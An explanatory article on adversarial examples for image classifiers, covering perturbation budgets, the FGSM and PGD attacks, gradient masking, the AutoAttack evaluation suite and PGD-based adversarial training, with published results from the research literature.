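# Adversarial training against FGSM and PGD attacks, and the use of generated test inputs as training data

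## What adversarial examples are and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network harder to fool. During training, an attack algorithm alters the inputs to cause errors, and the network learns from the altered inputs under their correct labels. The method addresses a common weakness of ordinarily trained image classifiers, which can name the wrong object after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration, a network that recognises a panda in one picture and something else in a second picture that looks identical.

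A second source of altered inputs is software engineering, where researchers write programs that search for new test cases on which a network fails and add them to the training data. To judge whether either practice works, researchers must first set a limit on how much the attacker may change an input and decide how to score the network.

### The classifier, its loss and two gradients

An image classifier is a function f with many adjustable numbers, called weights and written θ. It takes an image x, a list of pixel values, and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the prediction is, given the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. The loss on an image is about 0.11 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9,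 and about 2.30 if that probability is 0.1.

The loss depends on both the weights and the pixels, so one can differentiate it with respect to either. The gradient with respect to the weights, ∇θL, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, with the image held fixed. Training repeatedly takes small steps against this gradient to lower the loss. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and raises the loss by moving the pixels along the gradient with respect to the input, ∇xL, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients layer by layer, computes both.

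Five public collections of labelled images recur in the experiments:

- MNIST: small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels, 60,000 of them for training.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers): about 630,000 digits from photographs of house numbers.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, among them airplanes, cats and trucks.
- CIFAR-100: colour images of the same size in 100 classes, with 600 images per class.
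- ImageNet: more than 14 million photographs, of which most experiments use a subset with 1,000 classes.

### Norms and the perturbation budget

Write δ for the change that the attacker adds to the image. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, call δ successful if the highest-scoring class for x + δ is no longer y and if δ lies in a permitted set. In most work that set contains every δ whose size, by a stated norm, is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Two norms are common:

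- ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single value
- ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change

In an 8-bit image, each colour value of a pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can only be changed to something from 0 to 11, because attacks clip values that leave the valid range, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. The budget is written as a fraction because researchers usually rescale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, where eight levels are about 0.031.

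The ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by eight levels at once. The Euclidean length of such a change is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. An ℓ2 limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. With ε = 0.5, a common choice for CIFAR-10, the attacker may change every value by about 2.3 levels, or a single value by half its range.

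ε must be small enough that an image's correct label stays correct. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point to an earlier paper that claimed 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label, so the attack in that paper must have been weak.

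Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, with budgets of 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ2) for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (2026) still uses these settings. It covers 186 of the leaderboard's entries, and 98 of them are CIFAR-10 models at ℓ∞ 8/255. Much of what the field knows about robustness therefore comes from one small dataset at one budget. Mądry and colleagues used a much larger budget, ε = 0.3, for MNIST. Nearly every pixel in its images is either ink or blank background, and people can still read the digits after a change of that size.

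### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported adversarial examples in deep networks and gave them their name. They framed the attack as an optimisation problem in which the goal is to find the smallest change r to an image x, measured by the ℓ2 norm, such that the network assigns x + r to a chosen wrong class and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. This is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they approximated the solution with a general-purpose optimiser, L-BFGS. They found adversarial examples for every network and sample they tried. In one set of altered ImageNet pictures, which were hard to tell from the originals, the network classified every picture as "ostrich".

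Random noise reduced accuracy less than adversarial changes did, even when the noise was much larger. On MNIST, adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them were still classified correctly.

The paper also found, more surprisingly, that adversarial examples carry over between networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained networks on each, and built adversarial examples against one network from the first half. With the smallest perturbations that fooled that network, the examples fooled a network trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time. Enlarging the perturbations to a size of 0.1 raised this to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. The two networks shared some errors despite having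 no training images in common, which makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to chance features of one training run.

They also tried to fix the problem by mixing adversarial examples into the training data of a small MNIST network, continually replacing part of the pool of examples with new ones. The network's error on ordinary test images fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) alone. This result did not show how well the retrained network would resist a new attack.

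Attacks on learning systems are older than deep networks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) trace them to mid-2000s work on spam filters, which spammers could evade by slightly rewording a message. They call it a widespread misconception that the field began with Szegedy and colleagues' paper.

### What the attacker knows and may do

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, nobody could say what experiment would refute the claim. In the usual threat model for image classifiers, the attacker changes a trained network's inputs at test time, within the perturbation budget, to cause any wrong answer, or a particular one if the attack is targeted. The attacker cannot tamper with the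 training data or the weights.

The attacker also has white-box access, which is full knowledge of the network and its weights, and can compute ∇xL exactly. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and can at most send inputs and observe outputs. Carlini and colleagues assume white-box access, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Robustness against white-box attacks implies robustness against black-box attacks, but not the reverse.

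Attacks are much stronger when they are computed on the target network's own weights than on a copy of the network. Mądry and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network with projected gradient descent (PGD), a method that takes several small gradient steps on the input. With seven steps computed on its own weights, the network classified 50.0% of the images correctly. Its accuracy was 64.2% when they computed the steps on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when the copy had been trained only on ordinary images. The last test alone would have made the network seem nearly immune to attack.

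The norm-based budget has known faults. Real attackers need not keep their changes small. Someone who writes malware, for example, only needs it to run and escape detection. Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is "highly limited", but argue that a network that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. Croce and colleagues similarly describe robustness within the budget as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general. That seems right, so a good score within the budget is weak evidence of robustness to rotations, stickers or repainted road signs.

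### Random noise, fog and blur

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use a linear score to explain why random noise has so little effect. The score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average size m. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn. Noise with zero mean pushes some terms up and others down, so the expected shift is zero. If the weights are all of similar size, a typical random shift is about εm√n, which is smaller than the attacker's by a factor of √n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this factor is about 55.

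Training on random noise does little to protect a network against adversarial examples. In a control experiment on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues added random noise to the training images, using the same perturbation budget as their attack. The resulting networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial examples, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% for an ordinarily trained network of the same kind.

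Unlike adversarial perturbations, natural changes such as fog and blur are often plainly visible and are not chosen to fool a particular network. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set made by applying 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet's validation images. The paper defines corruption robustness as the average probability of a correct answer over images and corruptions, with corruptions weighted by how often they occur in the world. Adversarial robustness instead concerns the worst case within a small region around each image.

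An average can hide rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes. If a network correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 unaltered test images, its clean accuracy is 90%. If an attack then tries to alter each image within the budget and 550 are still classified correctly, the robust accuracy under that attack is 55%. The 100 images that the network already got wrong count as failures here too, since leaving an image unaltered is within the budget. The attack turned 350 of the 900 correct answers into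 errors, a success rate of 39%. The other 61% is not the robust accuracy, because it is a share of those 900 images rather than of all 1,000.

The 55% is an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy. If a second attack succeeds on 30 of the 550 surviving images, the figure falls to 52%. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact value is intractable in general, and NP-hard for norm-based budgets even with a single-layer network. Some methods can prove a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value. Published robust accuracies therefore nearly always come from attacks, and a weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps and the same budget.

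For this reason, robust accuracy has to be reported with the name of the attack and the perturbation budget. The common standard is AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. RobustBench lists every model's clean accuracy beside its AutoAttack accuracy, because improving robust accuracy often lowers clean accuracy.

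### Two sources of altered inputs

Machine-learning security researchers produce altered inputs for training with attacks like these, while software engineering researchers use test generators, programs that change existing inputs, called seeds, until a network misbehaves. The two approaches overlap. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) counts adversarial methods as one of the two main families of test-input generation, alongside coverage-based methods, which try to exercise as much of the network as possible.

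Test generation and adversarial attacks share some methods. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) alter seed inputs by following gradients with respect to the input while keeping the weights fixed, as an attacker does. But they look for inputs that make several networks built for the same task disagree and that also activate many neurons. They argue that adversarial examples exercise only a small part of a network's logic because they are limited to invisible changes.

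DeepXplore gives the example of a steering network that correctly turns left on one road image but turns right into the guardrail on a slightly darker version. Under the usual CIFAR-10 budget, an attacker can darken each pixel by at most eight levels on the 0-255 scale. Because of that limit, the altered image can keep its original label without anyone checking it. When a test generator changes the lighting or covers part of the scene, the label must be justified in some other way before the image is added to the training set.

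## How FGSM and PGD compute a perturbation, and when they miss one

Once the norm and the budget ε are fixed, a white-box attacker looks for the change δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, that makes the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) largest. A high enough loss guarantees a wrong answer. With ten classes, a cross-entropy loss above ln 10, about 2.30, means that the correct class has a probability below 0.1, so some other class must have a higher probability. FGSM and PGD only approximate the largest loss, so both can miss a perturbation that would have made the network misclassify the input.

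### One signed step

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM by replacing the loss with its tangent at x. Write g for the gradient ∇xL(θ, x, y). For a small change δ,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The first term does not depend on δ, and each of the others involves a single pixel value, so the attacker can maximise them one at a time. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = ε when gᵢ is positive and at δᵢ = −ε when gᵢ is negative. Together these choices give

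x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇xL(θ, x, y))

By the tangent approximation, the FGSM step raises the loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), or ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm. Suppose three pixel values have gradients of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and ε is 0.1. FGSM changes them by 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, for a predicted gain of 0.08. Every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε, however small its gradient. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best step follows the gradient, scaled to length ε, so the pixels with the largest gradients move most.

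FGSM computes a perturbation with one call to backpropagation. The earlier L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues took too much computation to repeat throughout training. FGSM was fast enough, so it became an early source of training data.

For a linear score, the tangent is the score itself, so FGSM finds the worst permitted change exactly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, changing one value shifts the score by only about 0.0003 on average, but changing all of them shifts it by 0.96. If a two-class model gives this image a score s of 0.9 and converts it into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 71% to 48% and flips the prediction. An MNIST-sized image has 784 values, so with the same average weight size and ε, the shift would be only 0.25, too little to change the prediction.

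Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on logistic regression, a linear model for which the attack is exact. The model was trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25. The attack also worked on nonlinear networks. A convolutional network for CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15% of FGSM images at ε = 0.1 and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. FGSM also changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave a photograph, with ε = 0.007, about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

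*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) presented FGSM's success as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation directly. Many networks consist of linear pieces, each valid in a small region of the input space, and the slope changes at the borders between regions. The paper's method locates every border along a straight line. The line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many regions, and such lines tended to cross more regions than lines in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation.

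Crossing a border between linear regions shows that the network is not a single linear function throughout the permitted region. But FGSM can still succeed if most entries of the gradient keep a useful sign along the step. The crossings matter more as a reason to be wary of long steps, since the gradient at x may no longer describe the loss where the step ends.

### How one step can overshoot

Suppose the attacker can change only one value, ε is 1, and a change of δ alters the loss by δ − δ². The slope at δ = 0 is 1, so FGSM predicts a gain of 1 and moves to δ = 1. The actual gain there is 1 − 1 = 0. FGSM misses the best point, δ = 0.5, where the gain is 0.25.

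An attack that takes steps of 0.25 and recomputes the slope after each one does better. Its first step reaches 0.25, where the slope has fallen to 0.5 but is still positive, so it continues in the same direction. The second step reaches 0.5, where the slope is zero, and the attack stops with a gain of 0.25.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio turned this idea into the basic iterative method. It starts at the original image, changes every pixel value by one level in the direction of the gradient's sign, recomputes the gradient and repeats. After each step it clips the values to keep them within ε levels of the original and between 0 and 255. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is enough for a value to change by the full ε levels. This gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16.

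Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using a standard Inception v3 classifier. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets, starting from ε = 2 intensity levels, but larger budgets hardly increased the damage until ε reached 32. The basic iterative method was the stronger attack at budgets below 48. At ε = 128, FGSM reduced accuracy to almost zero, but the noise also made the images unrecognisable to people. The researchers add that none of their methods guarantees an error on a given image.

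### PGD step by step

Mądry and colleagues kept the signed steps and the clipping, and began from a random point. Their attack, PGD, works as follows under an ℓ∞ budget:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered image.
3. Move every value by a step of size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the permitted region.
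5. Repeat the gradient, the step and the projection a fixed number of times.
6. If the network still answers correctly, restart from a new random point, up to a chosen number of restarts.

In symbols, each update is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇xL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where Π stands for the projection, which replaces a point outside the region with the nearest point inside it. Under an ℓ∞ budget, projection means clipping each value separately. With ε = 1 and steps of 0.4, a change that starts at 0 and keeps a positive gradient grows to 0.4, then 0.8, then 1.2, which the projection cuts back to 1. It stays at 1 until the gradient changes sign, and then the next step takes it to 0.6. Under an ℓ2 budget, projection shrinks the whole change. If ε is 1 and the change has length 1.25, the attack multiplies every entry by 0.8.

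PGD requires the user to choose the step size and the number of steps. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against seven steps of two pixel levels each, with a maximum change of eight levels in either direction. A pixel that starts at its original value can reach either limit in four steps. One that starts eight levels below its original value cannot reach the upper limit, 16 levels away, because seven steps move it at most 14 levels. For MNIST, with ε = 0.3, they used 40 steps of 0.01.

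Longer runs and more restarts find more errors. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM and 93.2% under one 40-step run of PGD. It fell to 91.8% with 100 steps, 90.4% with 40 steps and 20 restarts, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. The network and perturbation budget were the same throughout, so the 6.3-point drop from the first figure to the last is due entirely to a more thorough search.

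Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD gets stuck in poor local maxima by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at maxima that were far apart but had similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD, and called PGD a universal "first-order adversary". They conceded that PGD might miss isolated maxima with a much higher loss. Their evidence came from a few of their own networks and one loss function, and many published defences turned out to behave differently.

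In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. One network had ordinary training, and two had adversarial training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The two adversarially trained networks differed substantially in robust accuracy, but their average loss curves looked alike, and so did the agreement between successive gradients. The number of steps before the first wrong answer separated the networks more clearly. The study was small and used only one architecture, but its results are a reason not to treat a smooth loss curve as proof that an attack has worked.

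### When the gradient misleads

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients mislead an attack, so that the network looks robust although adversarial examples exist. Large scores alone can cause it. If the correct class's score leads every other by 12, each wrong class is about 6 millionths as probable as the correct one, which is still enough to yield a gradient. Multiplying all the scores by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but raises the lead to 120. The wrong classes' probabilities fall to about 10⁻⁵², which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then exactly zero, and a PGD attack that follows its sign does not move.

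Croce and Hein (2020) observed this in practice in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They ran 100 steps of PGD on a published CIFAR-10 network and found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change any of its decisions, made the attack effective again.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from the defence's own design. New attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partly, within each defence's stated limits on the attacker.

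Some of these defences contained a step with no usable derivative. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of on-off digits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually changes none of the digits, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoder to compute the network's output but substituted a smooth ramp for it to compute the gradient, a technique they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The encoding's inventors had reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 when they combined it with adversarial training, but the new attack reduced this to 30%. In the same study, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which had no encoding, kept 47%. Athalye and colleagues suggest that the encoded network did worse probably because it had trained against a weaker attack and had not adapted to a stronger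 one.

Other defences used randomness. One randomly resized and padded each ImageNet picture before classification. A gradient computed for one random draw is of little use for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation. The defence's inventors had considered an attack over a larger set of random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Their strongest attack had reduced accuracy to 32.8%. The averaged attack reduced it to 0%, even though it counted as successful only if the network misclassified the picture on all ten of ten random draws.

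In other cases the gradient had to pass through a very long computation and shrank or exploded. PixelDefend, for example, uses a model of natural images to replace each input with a similar but more probable image, which it then classifies. Because the replacement resembles the input, the attackers could compute the gradient as if the replacement step had left the image unchanged. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the claimed 46% to 9%.

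### Warning signs and adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a researcher suspect masking:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
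- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

A properly working gradient attack should rule out each of these signs. The evaluation of thermometer encoding had already contained one of them. A black-box attack, using adversarial examples made on a different network, had lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack had left it at 80%.

Passing all five checks is much weaker evidence than failing one. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) study defences that inject random noise into the network and argue that the five signs are not a conclusive test, because some obfuscated gradients do not produce them.

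A more demanding requirement is to test the defence with an adaptive attack, which researchers design after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. If the defender then changes the defence, the attack must change too. Athalye and colleagues also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing time. Making each adversarial example take ten seconds to compute instead of one does not make a defence more robust. A defender has to show that no attack method works, which is harder than finding one that does.

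Two of the nine defences, PGD adversarial training and a related method with weaker claims, were as robust as their inventors had claimed. The related method's accuracy was about 15% at half the usual perturbation budget.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take skilled work, and each new defence needs its own. Croce and Hein observed that even papers that tried to follow published evaluation guidelines could overestimate robustness. They built AutoAttack so that anyone could run a strong test without tuning it to the network. They traced the failures of ordinary PGD to its fixed step size, its cross-entropy loss, and evaluators' reliance on a single kind of attack.

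A fixed step size can keep PGD from reaching the point of highest loss. In the earlier example, where the loss changes by δ − δ², the highest loss is at 0.5. With steps of 0.4 instead of 0.25, PGD moves to 0.4, then to 0.8, and then keeps alternating between the two. Auto-PGD, or APGD, starts with a large step of 2ε and checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 of a 100-step run. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since the last check. It then resumes from the best point so far. In the example, steps of 0.2 would still alternate between 0.4 and 0.6, but steps of 0.1 would reach 0.5. APGD also adds momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next.

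To replace the cross-entropy loss, Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. (Logits are a network's raw scores.) It equals

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_other is the highest score among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the DLR is −2/4, or −0.5. It becomes positive once a wrong class takes the lead. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the ratio at −0.5, so inflated scores can no longer hide the gradient.

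The new loss, DLR, strengthened the attack more than APGD's new step rule did. Across 43 networks with ℓ∞ defences, the best ordinary version of PGD with cross-entropy loss left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Switching to APGD lowered this to 54.00%, and also switching the loss to DLR lowered it to 48.53%.

AutoAttack runs APGD with each of the two losses. The DLR run is targeted, aiming at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. FAB, an earlier attack, looks for the smallest change that moves the image into another class, and it can succeed on some networks with masked gradients. Square Attack doesn't use gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, judging them by the network's scores using 5,000 queries.

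Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on 49 networks from published defences whose predictions involve no randomness:

| Attack | Method | Networks, out of 49, where it left a lower accuracy than published | Largest shortfall against the best single attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | Gradient steps of adaptive size | 21 | 89 points |
| APGD, targeted DLR | The same steps, aimed at nine wrong classes | 45 | under 12 points |
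| FAB, targeted | Smallest change that reaches a wrong class | 39 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Random search without gradients | 17 | 70 points |

The shortfall of 89 points comes from a CIFAR-10 defence that kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0% under the targeted DLR run. On another network, FAB found no adversarial examples, the DLR run left 32.34% accuracy, and Square Attack left 20.44%. Together, the attacks left 18.50%, lower than any of them reached alone, because they succeeded on partly different images.

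AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 networks. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight. For the one exception, the original paper had run PGD for 200 steps with 180 restarts, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of its result with far less computation. AutoAttack was also adjusted to average over the random draws of randomised defences, and it gave lower accuracies than originally reported in all nine tests of them, by more than 10 points in seven.

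The networks of Mądry and colleagues lost little accuracy by comparison. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 44.04% under AutoAttack, while Mądry and colleagues had measured 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD on a network trained in the same way. Their conjecture about PGD therefore held up fairly well for the kind of network on which they had based it. On MNIST, however, accuracy was 90.57% under each of the two APGD runs and 88.56% under Square Attack, a random search that doesn't use gradients. Square Attack had found adversarial examples that both APGD runs missed, even on a network with no known gradient masking.

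### Cheaper and stronger tests

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how the RobustBench leaderboard allows for this by showing each model's accuracy under AutoAttack together with the best known estimate for that model, so that a stronger attack can correct the figure. The paper also presents a program that assembles a set of attacks from AutoAttack's components, whereas Croce and Hein had chosen their set by hand. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still described AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool.

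The full test takes hundreds of gradient computations per image, so researchers often cut it down. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, shortens the runs from 100 steps to 40 and tests a quarter of the images. It reports that the resulting accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. This difference is harmless when all the models in a comparison take the same test, but it could change the order of two close entries on the leaderboard. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) keeps all four attacks and runs them on 1,024 images. At that sample size, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about three points either way, which is larger than many reported differences between defences.

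A strong attack can also be unsuitable for comparing models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares image classifiers, most of them without adversarial training, on several qualities. AutoAttack reduced nearly all of those without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which left little to compare, so the study measured robustness with FGSM and PGD instead. It also cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Weaker attacks can rank ordinary networks by how quickly they fail, but the remaining accuracy does not show how the networks would perform against a determined attacker.

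*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a faster way to screen models, a 2025 measure by Song and colleagues that runs no attack. It scores how well a network separates the classes in its internal features and takes about a thirtieth as long as PGD. Song and colleagues tested it only on convolutional networks. Talluri built the measure into a testing program and reports that its rankings agree with AutoAttack's at a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81. At 0.81, if no models tie, the two methods would order about one pair of models in ten differently. That may be good enough to decide which models deserve a full test, though the figure comes from the program's own developer.

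Stronger attacks continue to lower earlier estimates of robustness. Talluri's survey cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The attack addresses a kind of masking in which one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the rest, which sends the search in a poor direction. The survey also cites Li and colleagues (2025), who found masking in TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, under certain training settings. Masking can therefore arise without any unusual component in the network.

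Kassis and colleagues (2025) re-examined defences that use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean each input before classification. Earlier tests had computed the gradients through the generator incorrectly and sampled its random output too few times. With both errors fixed, the defences' apparent robustness collapsed. PixelDefend, which also cleaned inputs with a generative model, had failed in much the same way seven years earlier.

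### What a failed attack proves

When an attack fails on an image, it shows only that a search with a particular loss, step size and starting points found no adversarial perturbation. Croce and Hein tested one CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Its accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy loss was 79.67%, which would suggest near-immunity, but the same network's accuracy was only 41.16% in the run with the targeted DLR loss.

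A certified bound gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper limit. The bound is the share of images for which a mathematical proof shows that no permitted change can alter the correct prediction. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.3, a verification method proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the true value lies within that 0.64-point range. When Croce and Hein wrote, however, provable defences could not match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets. The proofs also depend on correct software. Talluri summarises work by He and colleagues, who built a benchmark to test verification programs and found bugs in three established ones.

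## Adversarial training with PGD

PGD can also supply training data. Mądry and colleagues built a training method on it, starting from a statement of what a robust network should achieve:

minimise over θ: ρ(θ) = average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The attacker solves the maximisation inside the brackets, as before, while the trainer solves the minimisation outside by looking for weights that keep the loss low even under the worst permitted changes. Suppose a network's losses on two images are 0.1 and 0.2, and the worst permitted changes raise them to 3.0 and 0.4. Ordinary training minimises the average of the original losses, 0.15, whereas adversarial training minimises the average of the raised losses, 1.7, most of which comes from the first image.

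If an image's worst-case loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the correct class keeps a probability above one half everywhere in the permitted region, so no permitted change can cause an error. This guarantee requires the true maximum loss, but PGD finds only a high loss, which may be below the maximum.

Min-max problems of this kind go back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s. Two groups applied the idea to adversarial examples in 2015, using one-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues used PGD, which takes many steps, and argued from their experiments that it solves the inner maximization problem well enough for training.

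### Danskin's theorem

To lower ρ by gradient descent, one needs its gradient with respect to the weights. This looks difficult, because the worst δ changes whenever the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, removes the difficulty. If a single δ* attains the maximum and the loss is smooth in the weights, then

∇θ [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The trainer can therefore find the worst perturbation, treat it as a constant and compute the ordinary weight gradient on the altered image.

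For a model with a single weight θ and a loss of θδ − δ²/2, where δ is between −1 and 1, the worst change at θ = 0.6 is δ = 0.6. The worst loss for a given θ is θ²/2, which has a slope of 0.6 at θ = 0.6. Holding δ at 0.6 and differentiating the original loss with respect to θ gives δ, which is also 0.6. The two slopes agree because a slight shift in δ has almost no effect on the loss when δ is already at the value that maximizes it.

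Suppose the attack stops too early, at δ = 0.3. The computed slope is 0.3, which has the right sign but is half the correct size. If the search instead returned δ = −0.2, the slope would have the wrong sign, and the update would raise the worst loss.

PGD on a neural network generally finds a local maximum, so the theorem's conditions do not hold exactly. Mądry and colleagues reply that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region around it. The theorem applies to an attacker restricted to that region, so the update makes progress against that attacker, but it may not help against a worse perturbation elsewhere. The loss also has kinks because common network components, such as ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero), are not smooth. Training almost never lands exactly on a kink.

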